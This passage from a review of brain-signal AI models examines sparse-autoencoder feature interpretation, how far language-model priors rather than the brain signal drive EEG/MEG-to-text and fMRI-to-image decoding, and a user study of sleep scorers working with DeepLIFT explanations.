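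### Turning an edit back into a spectrum

Neurologists cannot read a list of 1,024 feature values, but they are used to reading frequency spectra. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues therefore trained another small network, the spectral decoder, to predict the original signal's spectrum from the model's activity. It predicts an amplitude (strength) and a phase (timing) for each of 64 frequency bins between 0 and 64 hertz.

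The decoder recovered amplitude well, with an R² of 0.816 for SleepFM, 0.783 for REVE and 0.772 for LaBraM. It could not recover phase, as the similarity between predicted and true phases was at most 0.22, where 1 is perfect. The researchers attribute this to pretraining methods that ignore exact timing. That explanation fits SleepFM better than REVE, which learns by rebuilding hidden waveforms and so has to place peaks correctly. Fine-tuning may have discarded the timing, or the decoder may be too simple to recover it.

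Whatever the cause, the loss limits what the tool can show a clinician. Epileptiform discharges are recognisable by their shape, which depends on phase. About three-quarters of the abnormal recordings in this collection contained such discharges, so for most patients with abnormal recordings, the spectrum leaves out a pattern that a neurologist would look for first.

In the team's worked example, an adult's abnormal recording had too much slow activity and a weak alpha rhythm (8–12 hertz). The team clamped the 104 features in SleepFM's second layer most closely aligned with abnormality, then the top 164. Slow activity fell, the alpha peak returned, and with 164 features clamped, the spectrum was within the normal range at all frequencies from 0.5 to 45 hertz.

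The authors call this "physical proof" that they had manipulated the intended concept, but that claim is too strong. They replaced the features with averages from normal recordings, so the spectrum was bound to move towards normal as they clamped more features. It is more informative that about 16 per cent of the dictionary was enough. A second curve, for 164 features chosen at random, would show how much of the change depends on choosing the right ones. SleepFM's tokens are also averages over all the electrodes, so its spectrum cannot show whether slowing affects one side of the head or both, which matters when a neurologist suspects a tumour or stroke.

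### A larger edit produces a larger response

Researchers often use a simpler method to name features, removing part of the input, such as the alpha rhythm, and looking for features whose activity changes. Cao, Li and Zhu (2026), in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, show how this can go wrong. Most of the power in EEG is at low frequencies, so removing the alpha band changes a recording much more than removing an equally wide band at a higher frequency. The features may simply be responding to the larger change.

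The study used two EEG models, CBraMod and REVE, and DINOv3, which was pretrained on pictures and received each recording as an image. The recordings came from three public datasets, on imagined movement, mental arithmetic and imagined speech. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders for each of the 27 combinations of model, dataset and layer group (early, middle or late), then filtered out either the alpha band or a control band at 30–34 hertz.

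They measured how often each feature was active before and after filtering, and compared the average changes:

R = average |f_alpha − f_original| / average |f_control − f_original|

Here f is the share of tokens for which a feature is active, and the average is taken over all features in the dictionary. If a feature is active for 10 per cent of tokens in the original recordings, 13 per cent without alpha and 11 per cent without the control band, it adds 3 points to the top of the fraction and 1 to the bottom. Across the 27 combinations, R averaged 7.33 and was always above 1. These ratios suggest that the dictionaries contain alpha features, but are not enough on their own to establish it.

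But the two edits were far from equal. Depending on the dataset, removing alpha moved the signal between 3.4 and 8.3 times as far from the original as removing the control band did. Cao and colleagues therefore matched the edits separately for each stretch of recording. They defined distortion as the squared distance between the original signal x and the filtered signal x′, relative to the size of the original:

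D = ‖x − x′‖² / ‖x‖²

The edit with less distortion stays as it is. The other one is mixed with the original until both have the same distortion:

mixed signal = (1 − λ)x + λx′, with λ = √(D_smaller / D_larger)

For example, if removing alpha gives a distortion of 0.16 and removing the control band gives 0.0025, λ is √(0.0025 / 0.16) = 0.125, so the mixed signal is seven-eighths original and one-eighth filtered.

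After matching, the average R fell from 7.33 to 1.42 and the median was 1.24, with 19 of the 27 combinations still above 1. Most of the apparent preference for alpha had come from the size of the edit. The remaining preference was strongest in REVE, which was above 1 in all nine of its combinations and averaged 1.81. CBraMod was above 1 in seven and averaged 1.41, while DINOv3 averaged 1.02 and exceeded 1 only on imagined speech. Training on EEG may make a network more sensitive to alpha, but the models also differ in design and, in some cases, in dictionary size.

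### What the matching leaves open

Matching changed what was tested as well as the result. In the imagined-movement recordings, the typical λ for alpha was 0.12, so the matched edit weakened the alpha band by only about an eighth, while the control edit removed its band entirely. The result is therefore about slightly weakening the alpha rhythm rather than removing it.

Matching distortion is also only one way to make two edits equal in size. A band that loses one-eighth of its amplitude loses 1 − (7/8)², or 23 per cent, of its energy. In the example above, the alpha edit would still remove 15 times as much energy as the control edit, even though the two distortions are the same. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their matching does not equalise energy. When they divided the original responses by the energy removed, the ratio was 0.28, and none of the 27 combinations was above 1. Dividing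 by the distance moved gave a ratio of 1.32. These calculations assume that a response grows in proportion to the edit, so they cannot replace direct matching, but they show that the result depends heavily on how the size of an edit is measured.

The single control band is another weakness. Kommineni and colleagues found that models trained to rebuild waveforms represent slow activity better than fast activity. Such a model may respond more to any edit around 10 hertz than to one at 30–34 hertz, even if it doesn't distinguish alpha from nearby frequencies. Control bands just below and just above alpha would help show whether the response is specific to alpha.

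The test recordings came from only 2 people for imagined movement, 4 for mental arithmetic and 15 for imagined speech. The researchers resampled these people and got a range of 1.29 to 1.49 for the average ratio, but they warn against treating it as a margin of error for new patients. The 27 combinations share the same people and models, so 19 out of 27 is weaker evidence than 19 successes in 27 separate experiments. Most combinations also used only one trained autoencoder, which matters because Duan and Qiu's features survived retraining poorly.

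### From "responds to" to "represents"

Cao and colleagues then tested unfiltered recordings. They took features that had seemed selective for alpha in a separate test with six frequency bands, and correlated their activity with the strength of alpha. Alpha detectors should have shown clearly positive correlations. The average correlation was −0.073, and it was negative in 23 of the 27 combinations. Ignoring the sign, the average was 0.143, compared with 0.101 for other equally active features. So the chosen features are related to alpha, but a correlation of 0.143 corresponds to only about 2 per cent of the variation, and many of the features become less active when alpha is stronger.

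The study sets out which claims each kind of evidence can support. The table applies its scheme to alpha.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Result for alpha |
|---|---|---|
| The features respond to removing alpha | Their activity changes when the band is missing | Found in all 27 combinations |
| They respond more to alpha than to one other band | The difference remains when both edits are equally large | Found in 19 of 27, for one definition of "equally large" |
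| They respond specifically to alpha | The response is larger than for a range of other edits of the same size | Not tested |
| A particular feature represents alpha | That feature passes the test of specificity and tracks alpha in unedited recordings | Not shown; the association is weak and its direction varies |

The last claim concerns a single feature, but R averages over the whole dictionary. TopK makes R even less informative about single features because it fixes the number of active features, so one can become active only if another drops out. A small change in the recording can switch many features near the cut-off on or off, which raises R even if no feature detects alpha.

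Naming a feature also does not show that the model uses it in its decisions. Cao and colleagues left this question out because their comparisons were not fair enough to answer it.

The same standards apply to the clinical features found by Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues. The names "abnormality" and "age" are based on associations in unedited recordings and on edits to the model's activity. The random order in their steering test controls for the number of clamped features but not for how far the edit moves the activity, so the problem that Cao and colleagues identified could still affect the results. Excess selectivity is less vulnerable to this problem than R, because a larger edit would tend to harm both probes. Still, a fairer comparison would use random sets of features that move the activity equally far.

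If software reported that a model had "detected slowing", a neurologist would take this to mean that a feature represents slow waves. To justify that claim, the developer would need to add slow waves to normal recordings, make other changes of the same size for comparison, and show that the feature responds to the slow waves in people whose recordings were not used to choose it. Without those tests, the software could accurately report only that a feature more common in abnormal recordings was active, which is much less useful to know about a patient.

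## Text and images decoded from the brain: how much comes from the brain signal

The clinical models in the last section choose between labels such as normal and abnormal, but a decoder that writes sentences or draws pictures chooses among an enormous number of possible outputs. Signals measured outside the skull are too weak to narrow these down to one, so developers add a language model or an image generator that has learned from ordinary text or pictures which outputs are likely. This second model supplies the prior, which is how likely each output is before any brain signal is considered. With a strong prior, a decoder can produce a fluent sentence or a sharp picture from very little brain activity, so the quality of the output is weak evidence of how much of it came from the brain.

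### Multiplying the signal by the prior

An ideal decoder gives each candidate text a score:

score of a text = P(signal | text) × P(text)

The first factor is the text's fit to the brain signal, meaning the probability of recording this signal if the person meant this text. The second is the text's prior probability. Suppose a patient is trying to say word A. The signal fits A twice as well as it fits word B, but after the preceding words, the language model considers B ten times as likely as A. The ratio of A's score to B's is:

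2/1 × 1/10 = 1/5

The decoder writes B, at odds of 5 to 1, although the brain evidence pointed to A.

If the probabilities are accurate, B is the right word in five out of six such cases. In the sixth, the person wanted to say something unusual, and the listener could not tell from the fluent output that the word was wrong. More brain evidence can reverse the result. If the patient tried the word four times and each recording independently favoured A by 2 to 1, the combined signal would favour A by 16 to 1, making A the more likely word overall by 1.6 to 1.

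Developers usually add logarithms instead of multiplying, and give the prior a weight α:

log score = log P(signal | text) + α log P(text)

With α = 1, this is the same rule. With α = 2, prior odds of 10 to 1 count as 100 to 1.

### Brain2Qwerty

Meta's Brain2Qwerty decodes sentences from brain activity recorded while people type them. Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Brain-to-Text Decoding* on 35 healthy volunteers, all skilled typists and native Spanish speakers. Twenty wore an EEG cap and 20 sat in an MEG scanner; five did both. They read each sentence one word at a time, waited 1.5 seconds, and typed it from memory without seeing the letters they typed.

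The decoder has three stages. A convolutional network first predicts each key from half a second of signal, starting 200 milliseconds before the keystroke. A transformer then revises these predictions using the rest of the sentence. Finally, a language model trained on Spanish Wikipedia scores possible letter sequences, and a search combines its scores, weighted by α, with the transformer's. The researchers tried a range of values for α and chose 5. The best value depends on the scale of the two scores and on how confident the transformer's predictions are, so a weight of 5 does not mean that the language model counts five times as much as the brain signal.

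The character error rate, the number of single-character corrections needed per character of the right sentence, averaged 32 per cent with MEG and 67 per cent with EEG. The version published in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2026 has slightly lower rates. *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* (Dolan, 2026) reports 29 per cent for MEG and 18 per cent for the best participant, and The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* gives 65 per cent for EEG.

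The preprint shows how the stages changed one MEG sentence, which means "the benefit outweighs the risks":

| Stage | Text | Wrong letters |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence the participant read | EL BENEFICIO SUPERA LOS RIESGOS | – |
| Convolutional network alone | EL GEFEDISIO SUIERA NOA RIESTII | 10 |
| With the transformer | EL GENEFICON CUPERA LOS RIESGOO | 5 |
| With the language model | EL BENEFICIO SUPERA LOS RIESGOS | 0 |

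With MEG, the first stage alone misidentified 52 per cent of the characters that participants had typed correctly. Always guessing the most common character would get about 86 per cent wrong, so a large part of the performance comes from the brain signal. Adding the transformer reduced the error to 38 per cent, and the language model reduced it by roughly another 7 percentage points, after allowing for the few mistyped characters.

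Removing the language model does not remove the whole prior, because the transformer also learns which letters and words tend to occur together. Without the language model, the error rate was 17 per cent for determiners such as "la" and "los", but 68 per cent for words that were missing from the training sentences. The decoder did no better than chance on the letters z, k and w, which are rare in Spanish. It would therefore help a patient spell an unfamiliar name much less than its average error rate suggests. That average also comes from few sentences, because the experiment used 128 different sentences and set aside about a tenth of them for testing.

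EEG gave the language model much less information from the brain. One participant typed "la presencia de los tipos impone los retos", and the decoder wrote "la declarada de los celos eran a los actos". All the words are Spanish, but the sentence makes no sense. The parts it got right were mostly short, common words that a language model could have predicted without the brain signal.

### Signs of finger movements

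If the decoder detects finger movements, it should confuse keys that are close together. Lévy and colleagues found this pattern when they tested the decoder without the language model, with a correlation of 0.73 between keyboard distance and confusion. When they sorted the first stage's internal activity into two groups, the groups matched the left-hand and right-hand keys exactly. A prior based on Spanish spelling would not be expected to produce either pattern.

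Eye movements, which the fist decoder described earlier probably relied on, are an unlikely explanation here. The screen showed no letters during typing, only a small square in the centre that turned by the same amount at every keystroke. But some of the signal could come from feeling the finger move and touch the key, rather than from the intention to move. The half-second window continues for 300 milliseconds after the keystroke, and a simple linear decoder was most accurate 40 milliseconds after it. A paralysed person would not experience these sensations in the same way.

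Typing rhythm explains little of Brain2Qwerty's performance, although a network could work it out from the half-second windows. At 152 characters a minute, keystrokes are about 0.4 seconds apart, so neighbouring windows often overlap and share some measurements. This overlap could reveal the rhythm, which may differ between letters. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) tested this by replacing the MEG with artificial signals that had the same overlap. Accuracy, averaged so that every character counted equally, fell from 34.9 to 6.8 per cent, where chance is 3.45 per cent.

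It can be hard to tell how much of a decoded sentence comes from the brain signal and how much from the language model. A participant meant to type the sentence in the table but typed "EK BENEFUCUI SYOERA KIS RUESGIS", and the decoder still produced the intended sentence. Lévy and colleagues credit the language model with correcting the typing, but the brain signal could have supplied much of the correction. All ten wrong letters are one key to the left of the intended ones, as if the right hand had been resting in the wrong place, so the fingers may have made nearly the correct movements.

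### A stronger language model

Meta announced Brain2Qwerty v2 in June 2026. In *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) trained it on 22,000 sentences from nine people, with ten hours of MEG from each. It decodes a continuous recording without needing the timing of each key press. According to *Text Without Typing*, an encoder first turns the recording into characters, and a second network groups the encoder's internal activity into words. Qwen3-4B, a large language model fine-tuned for this task, then uses both outputs to write the sentence.

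The Decoder gives error rates for three versions, in per cent:

| Version | Wrong characters | Wrong words |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 28 | 55 |
| Encoder with the kind of language model used in v1 | 26 | 43 |
| Full v2 | 31 | 39 |

The large language model gets more words right but more characters wrong, because it writes a fluent sentence even when the signal does not support one. For the participant with the worst results, the target was "cars are not allowed on this road" and the output was "had she not fallen down the stairs". A reader would have seen from a string of misspelled words that something had gone wrong. Someone deciding whether to believe a message may therefore be worse off with the large language model, even though its error rate is 39 per cent rather than 43 per cent.

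Better language modelling accounts for only part of the progress. The encoder alone got about half the characters wrong with 20 hours of training data, and about a quarter wrong with 90 hours. More brain recordings probably account for much of this gain, though some may come from training on more English sentences, since an encoder can learn spelling too.

Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) compares the system's 61 per cent word accuracy with 8 per cent for other non-invasive methods. The lower figure matches the result of an earlier fMRI study, and fMRI is too slow to follow individual keystrokes. The gap therefore reflects a different recording method and task as well as a better decoder. Implanted electrodes still do far better, with word error rates below 2 per cent for typing.

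### Replacing the brain signal with noise

The most direct way to measure what the prior can do alone is to give the decoder random numbers instead of brain data. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) did this with models meant to turn EEG into the sentences people were reading. Each model passed EEG features for every word to a pretrained language model such as BART, which wrote the text.

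The researchers trained and tested the models on every combination of EEG and noise. They also varied the use of teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct previous word before it predicts the next one. This is common in training, but a patient's device could not do it because nobody would know the correct words in advance. The table shows BART's BLEU-1 scores, which roughly measure the percentage of output words that also occur in the correct sentence.

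| Training input | Test input | With teacher forcing | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.3 | 13.7 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.3 | 13.9 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.7 | 14.1 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.7 | 14.2 |

Teacher forcing nearly tripled the score, and the EEG made no useful difference. Without teacher forcing, BART decoded the EEG for a mildly negative film review as "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946."

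The second and fourth rows test different things. Training on EEG and testing on noise shows whether a particular model depends on its input. Training and testing on noise shows whether a model could get the same score without a brain signal, by using something else in the data. A decoder can pass the first test and still fail the second.

In *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) repeated the noise test with eight models on the same reading data and again found no statistically detectable difference between EEG and noise. They argue that the problem is the data, because EEG varies so much from day to day that models need repeated recordings of the same sentence. They collected a new dataset, COFETT, in which participants silently recalled each sentence 4 or 16 times over several days. Their models predict a vector representing a sentence's meaning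 instead of generating its text. On COFETT, the correlation between predicted and correct vectors was 0.17 for the T5-based model, compared with 0.06 for noise.

This is weak evidence that EEG can be turned into text. The noise scores for COFETT match those for the old dataset to two decimal places for all eight models. Separate experiments on different sentences would be very unlikely to produce matching scores, so the scores may have been copied from one dataset to the other. The training and test recordings also came from different sessions with the same person, and sentences recur across sessions. A model could therefore do well by recognising a sentence it had already learned, perhaps from its length, without being able to decode a new one.

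### Word timing as a shortcut

Noise can also contain useful information if the places where researchers cut it are informative. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025) decoded words that people heard or read. The program took a three-second window of the recording from the start of each word and gave a transformer all the windows in a sentence together. Most words last much less than three seconds, so neighbouring windows contain many of the same measurements at shifted positions. If one word starts 0.2 seconds after another, the shift is 0.2 seconds. The network can detect this shift, which indicates that the first word was short and so more likely to be "the" than "understand".

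Jayalath and Parker Jones tested how much this matters with recordings of one person listening to about 80 hours of speech. The decoder chose among the 50 most frequent words, so the chance level was 2 per cent.

| Input | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| MEG, all words in a sentence decoded together | 22.3 |
| Artificial signal with the same overlaps | 22.0 |
| Only the time between words | 22.9 |
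| MEG, each word decoded separately | 9.5 |
| Artificial signal without overlaps | 5.8 |

Decoding from the artificial signal worked almost as well as decoding from the brain signal, and decoding from the timing alone worked slightly better than either. Nearly all of the gain from decoding the words together, which had seemed to be a major advance, came from how the researchers had prepared the input. Jayalath, Landau and Parker Jones used the same approach in *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2025) for what they called the first non-invasive result clearly above chance, so part of that result may need rechecking.

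Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal shortcuts confound non-invasive auditory language decoding and motivate shortcut-free evaluation*, found the same problem and two related ones. If a network processes one sentence at a time, the number of windows reveals the number of words, and one-word sentences are often "yes" or "okay". If the network numbers each moment of a recording, the last number reveals how long the sentence lasted. When all participants heard the same sentences, a network trained on noise could use the duration to recognise which sentence was playing. The network trained on noise had a phoneme error rate, a measure of wrong speech sounds, of 0.244, compared with 0.362 for one trained on real recordings. The latter may have done worse because it fitted irrelevant variation in the recordings.

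The two teams removed the shortcuts in different ways and reached different conclusions. Zhang, Li and colleagues gave the decoder fixed-length stretches of recording with no information about where words or sentences began. For single words, the decoder then did slightly better with brain recordings than with noise on one of three datasets. For sentences, it did not do consistently better. Jayalath and Parker Jones still supplied the start time of each word but decoded every word separately. This task is easier, and a working device would need a way to get the start times, such as asking the user to attempt one word at a time.

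On this easier task, the signal and the prior helped each other. Jayalath and Parker Jones built 100 short patient requests from 92 possible words, using separate recordings of each word, and combined five recordings per word. They measured the percentage of wrong words:

| Evidence | Wrong words (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Brain recordings alone | 74.3 |
| Language model alone | 73.8 |
| Both | 36.6 |
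| Language model with recordings assigned to the wrong words | 88.3 |
| Language model with noise | 97.1 |

Two sources that are each wrong about three-quarters of the time can do much better together if they make different mistakes. The brain recordings helped most with verbs, for instance, while the language model was good at words such as "the" and "to". Researchers also need to report results for the language model alone, because noise made the output worse than no input did. The decoder processed the noise as if it were brain signal, which turned sensible guesses into wrong ones. Compared only with noise, the brain signal would have seemed to remove 60 points of error instead of 37.

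Even so, the prior has a large effect. Telling the language model that a patient was making a short request to hospital staff reduced the error from 55.2 to 36.6 per cent with the same brain data. That instruction would make the decoder less accurate for a patient who wanted to talk about something else, such as football.

### Pictures from brain scans

The same problem is harder to see in image decoders. Suppose a person in a scanner looks at a photograph of a beach, and the decoder recovers only the idea of a beach. An image generator can then add waves, sand and sunlight, and the picture will look very similar to the original. Choosing one of 1,024 categories takes only 10 bits of information (2¹⁰ = 1,024), while the details of a photograph take many thousands.

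In *BrainBits* (2024), Mayo and colleagues measured how much of the output comes from the brain signal by limiting the information that the generator receives from the recording. They compressed the recording to a few values, trained the decoder on those, and repeated this with progressively more values. If the pictures stop improving after a few values, the generator must be supplying the rest. They found that surprisingly little information from the brain was enough to reach nearly the full quality of existing methods. They recommend publishing the full curve of quality against the amount of brain information, together with the score of a decoder that receives no brain data and the best score that the generator could achieve with perfect information.

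Shirakawa and colleagues used a different test in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024). Many image decoders had been trained and tested on the same large fMRI collection, in which the test pictures resembled the training ones. When the researchers used another dataset whose test categories were missing from training, the reconstructions became much worse. Part of the reason is mathematical. Many decoders use linear regression to predict a list of image features ŷ from the scan, and such a prediction is always a weighted sum of the features yᵢ of the training pictures:

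ŷ = Σ cᵢyᵢ

The scan determines only the weights cᵢ. If the training pictures fall into a few clusters, such as animals, food and beaches, the prediction can only be a mixture of those clusters, whatever the person sees. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. The generator then turns the mixture into a realistic picture, which hides the failure.

Newer image decoders are designed to use more information from the scan. Live Science's *This AI finds patterns in visual brain activity* describes Brain-IT, which researchers presented in April 2026. It learns a separate vector for each voxel, a small block of brain tissue in an fMRI scan, to capture what that voxel responds to. It uses these vectors to predict a picture's rough layout and content, then passes both to an image generator. A category such as "beach" doesn't specify a layout, so predicting the layout from the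 scan could make the pictures depend more on the brain. Researchers could test this by showing people several beaches with different layouts and checking whether the decoder can match each scan to the right one. Live Science describes the results as eerily accurate, but a generator with a good prior can also give that impression.

### Why a heatmap cannot settle the question

A heatmap divides the decoder's score among the sensors, and the prior does not come from a sensor. In the example with words A and B, the natural logarithms of the odds for B are:

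signal: log(1/2) = −0.69

prior: log(10) = 2.30

total: −0.69 + 2.30 = 1.61

A perfectly faithful heatmap could divide only the −0.69 among the sensors, so its scores would add up to evidence against the word the decoder wrote. If the map ignored the sign, as many do, it would still be accurate about the sensors, but a reader who saw activity over the movement areas would wrongly conclude that the patient's brain had produced B.

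Heatmaps would not reveal the timing shortcut either. The network finds the shift between windows by comparing measurements from real sensors, so those sensors would receive high scores even though the useful information was the time between words. To show that the brain activity at those sensors was unnecessary, researchers would have to train a second model on artificial signals.

Software could explain its output more helpfully by showing users the text before and after the language model changed it. A reader who saw that the encoder's letters looked nothing like "had she not fallen down the stairs" would know to ask again. This comparison would still understate the role of the prior, because the encoder has also learned some spelling and grammar. Developers could estimate the effect of that learning by training a copy of the encoder on noise and publishing its error rate next to the real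 encoder's.

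## Sleep specialists working with and without explanations

Researchers have to watch a model's intended users doing their normal work to find out whether explanations help them decide when to accept its output. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) estimate that only about 5 per cent of evaluations of explanations test real users on real tasks. Their own study tested eight professional sleep scorers, all with at least four years' experience. The scorers marked brief awakenings in overnight recordings unaided, with a model that only made suggestions, and with a model that also explained its suggestions.

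### Finding arousals

An arousal is a brief disruption of sleep visible in the EEG. Doctors use the number of arousals per hour of sleep to help diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops. Scorers look through many channels, including brain activity, eye movements, muscle activity, breathing and pulse, and mark where each arousal begins.

The model was a version of DeepSleep, a convolutional network rather than a foundation model. Kraft and colleagues had trained it for this one task on labelled recordings from a hospital in Esslingen, Germany. For each moment, it output a confidence that an arousal was starting, and the software suggested an arousal wherever that confidence passed 0.11. They set the threshold this low because they considered a missed arousal worse than a false alarm that a scorer could reject.

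In the version with explanations, scorers could also see the model's confidence over time, the threshold, and attributions for each suggestion. A bar chart ranked the channels by their total attribution across many arousals. The top three were abdominal breathing movements, pulse, and chest breathing movements. This is surprising because the scoring guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the EEG. Arousals often come with disturbed breathing or a faster pulse, so the model may have learned a shortcut that fails when breathing is disturbed but the person stays asleep. The ranking may also partly reflect the attribution method.

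### How DeepLIFT divides the credit

The attributions came from DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. DeepLIFT compares the network's output for the actual recording with its output for a reference input, then divides the difference among the inputs:

sum of contributions = output for the recording − output for the reference

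In the earlier example, two electrodes pick up the same spike, each with a strength of 1, and the network caps their total at 1. With a reference of zeros, the sum rises from 0 to 2 and the capped output rises from 0 to 1. DeepLIFT divides the change in the output by the change in the sum to get a multiplier of ½, so each electrode receives ½ instead of the zero it gets from the gradient. DeepLIFT also needs only one backward pass, which makes it fast enough for interactive software.

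The result depends on the reference. For pictures of handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues used a blank background, but a sleep recording has no obvious equivalent. Kraft and colleagues used random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and acknowledge that this may distort the explanations for some channels. They had rescaled some channels to run from 0 to 1, and about two-thirds of the noise values fall outside that range.

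For one arousal, they compared DeepLIFT with GradientSHAP, a method that averages gradients between the recording and several references. The two methods ranked the channels in nearly the same order (correlation 0.93), but for most channels they agreed only weakly on which moments mattered. They agreed least on pulse, the second most important channel in the bar chart. Because both methods used the same kind of noise as a reference, their similar rankings do not show that either is faithful, and a deletion test would be needed to show that.

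Kraft and colleagues argue that unfaithful explanations would be a chance to test whether scorers notice the problem. One scorer did remark that the model used very different data from what a scorer normally looks at, and another wanted it to pay more attention to the EEG. Even so, the scorers rated the explanations 8.5 out of 10 for plausibility on average, and all eight called them completely understandable.

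The display also showed only positive attributions above a cut-off, so scorers saw what had counted towards an arousal but not what had counted against it. Every suggestion, right or wrong, therefore came with supporting evidence.

### Where the gain of 30 per cent comes from

Each scorer worked on four recordings, marking the part from the start of the night until 1 a.m. They had the model's suggestions throughout for two of the recordings, and marked the other two unaided before revising their marks with the model's help. In each pair, only one recording came with explanations. The order of the four sessions was random.

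The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of marks that are correct) and recall (the share of real arousals that the scorer marked):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here, "correct" means matching the hospital's original annotations, the standard used to train the model.

| Help from the model | Model alone | Scorers with help | Scorers' F1 divided by model's F1 | Median time (minutes) |
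|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start, without explanations | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 18 |
| From the start, with explanations | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 36 |
| As a later check, without explanations | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 38 |
| As a later check, with explanations | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 66 |

Kraft and colleagues report that explanations improved performance in the later check by about 30 per cent. This figure compares the scorers' F1 divided by the model's F1, which was 0.90 with explanations and 0.69 without. The scorers' own F1 was only 13 per cent higher with explanations (0.59 against 0.52). The rest of the gain arises because the model did worse on the recording that came with explanations (0.66 against 0.75), which raised the ratio.

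The researchers divided the scorers' results by the model's score because every condition used a different recording. But the ratio measures how close scorers came to the model, so a scorer who accepted every suggestion and added nothing would score 1.00. Kraft and colleagues warn that a high ratio may reflect trust or compliance rather than improvement.

Even the smaller difference of 0.07 may not come from the explanations, because the recording used with them may have been easier for people to score. Comparing scorers' unaided first passes on the two recordings could help settle this, but the published F1 scores for unaided work combine the recordings. When scorers had help from the start, their F1 was slightly lower with explanations than without.

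Doctors usually care more about the total number of arousals than about each one. The timing of the help affected the accuracy of this total more than the explanations did. Scorers who had suggestions from the start, without explanations, counted 43 per cent too few arousals on average. In the later check with explanations, they counted 14 per cent too few. But the effect of timing cannot be separated from differences between recordings, and a scorer who misses ten arousals and marks ten false ones still gets the right total.

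### Correct by whose standard?

A single expert had annotated each of the hospital's recordings, and other experts might have marked them differently. Kraft and colleagues therefore built a second standard from the unaided marks of their eight scorers and the hospital's annotations. They grouped marks that were close in time and discarded any that only one person had made. An algorithm then estimated which groups were real arousals and how reliable each scorer was, repeatedly using each estimate to improve the other.

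The table gives average results for the two recordings that scorers first marked unaided. It combines help with and without explanations.

| Standard | Scoring | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital annotations | Scorers unaided | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| | Scorers with help | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| | Model alone | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Consensus | Scorers unaided | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
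| | Scorers with help | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| | Model alone | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.51 |

By the hospital's standard, the model's help clearly improved scoring. By the consensus, scorers found more of the arousals but also marked more false ones, and their F1 stayed the same. (The unaided consensus figures include the hospital's annotations as a ninth scorer. For the eight participants alone, recall was 0.67 and precision 0.52.)

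The counts of correct and false marks depend heavily on the choice of standard. The average scorer had about 47 more marks after the later checks. That meant 30 more correct marks and 17 more false ones by the hospital's standard, but 13 more correct and 34 more false by the consensus. The hospital's expert had marked 160 arousals in these recordings, while the consensus contained only 76.

The scorers also disagreed widely with one another. Working unaided on the same recordings, one made 48 marks and another 212. Their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The calculation understates agreement because it leaves out long stretches that nobody marked, but the consensus is still a weak guide to the truth. It also favours unaided scoring, because the unaided marks helped define it.

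The safest conclusion is that the model moved scorers towards the habits of the people who had labelled its training data. F1 scores against the hospital's standard varied less between scorers when they had the model's help, which could be useful to a sleep laboratory that wants all its staff to score alike. But if a laboratory's experts disagree with the hospital's standard, using the software would still move their scoring towards it.

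The low threshold probably caused many of the false marks. When Kraft and colleagues raised it from 0.11 to 0.29, the model's F1 against the consensus rose from 0.51 to 0.59. They chose the new value using the test recordings, so the gain may be smaller on other recordings. Still, by this measure, raising the threshold improved the model's accuracy more than the model's help improved the scorers'. Four of the eight scorers had asked for a higher threshold, and one preferred adding a few missed arousals to deleting many false ones.

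### Trust rose more than accuracy

At the end of the study, the scorers rated their confidence and trust from 1 to 10. On average, they gave their own manual scoring 8.4, the model without explanations 7.3, and the model with explanations 8.8. They trusted the model with explanations slightly more than themselves, although only 35 per cent of its suggestions were correct by the consensus and 62 per cent by the hospital's standard.

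All eight also said that the explanations had helped them check the suggestions, and their behavior gives this some support. In the later check, half of the scorers deleted marks when they had explanations, while only one did so without them. But they also added more marks with explanations than without. One scorer said that evaluation went much faster with explanations. This scorer worked about 1.5 times as fast with them when help came from the start, but took about twice as long with them in the later check.

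Kraft and colleagues use the phrase "misplaced trust" for one participant, scorer 5, who said the model had marked 95 per cent of arousals correctly. Scorer 5 made 212 marks unaided, of which 56 matched the consensus. After the later checks, scorer 5 had 311 marks, of which 75 matched. Those 75 covered all but one of the consensus arousals, but the other 236 marks were false, and the F1 score stayed at 0.39.

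In another session, scorer 5 had suggestions from the start and no explanations. Scorer 5 looked only at the places the model had highlighted, accepted nearly all of its suggestions, and finished in five minutes. The resulting count was the most accurate of the eight because the model did well on that recording. The strategy is still risky, because a scorer who checks only the highlighted places will overlook any arousals the model missed. Explanations could not have revealed those omissions, because the software explained only the suggestions it made.

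Judged by a questionnaire alone, scorer 5's enthusiasm would have counted as a success. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) surveyed 97 user studies in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* and found that explanations had mixed effects on trust. Some of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, and others measured it by how often people agreed with the model. Agreement also rises when people accept more of the model's errors.

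### Do explanations help clinicians catch errors?

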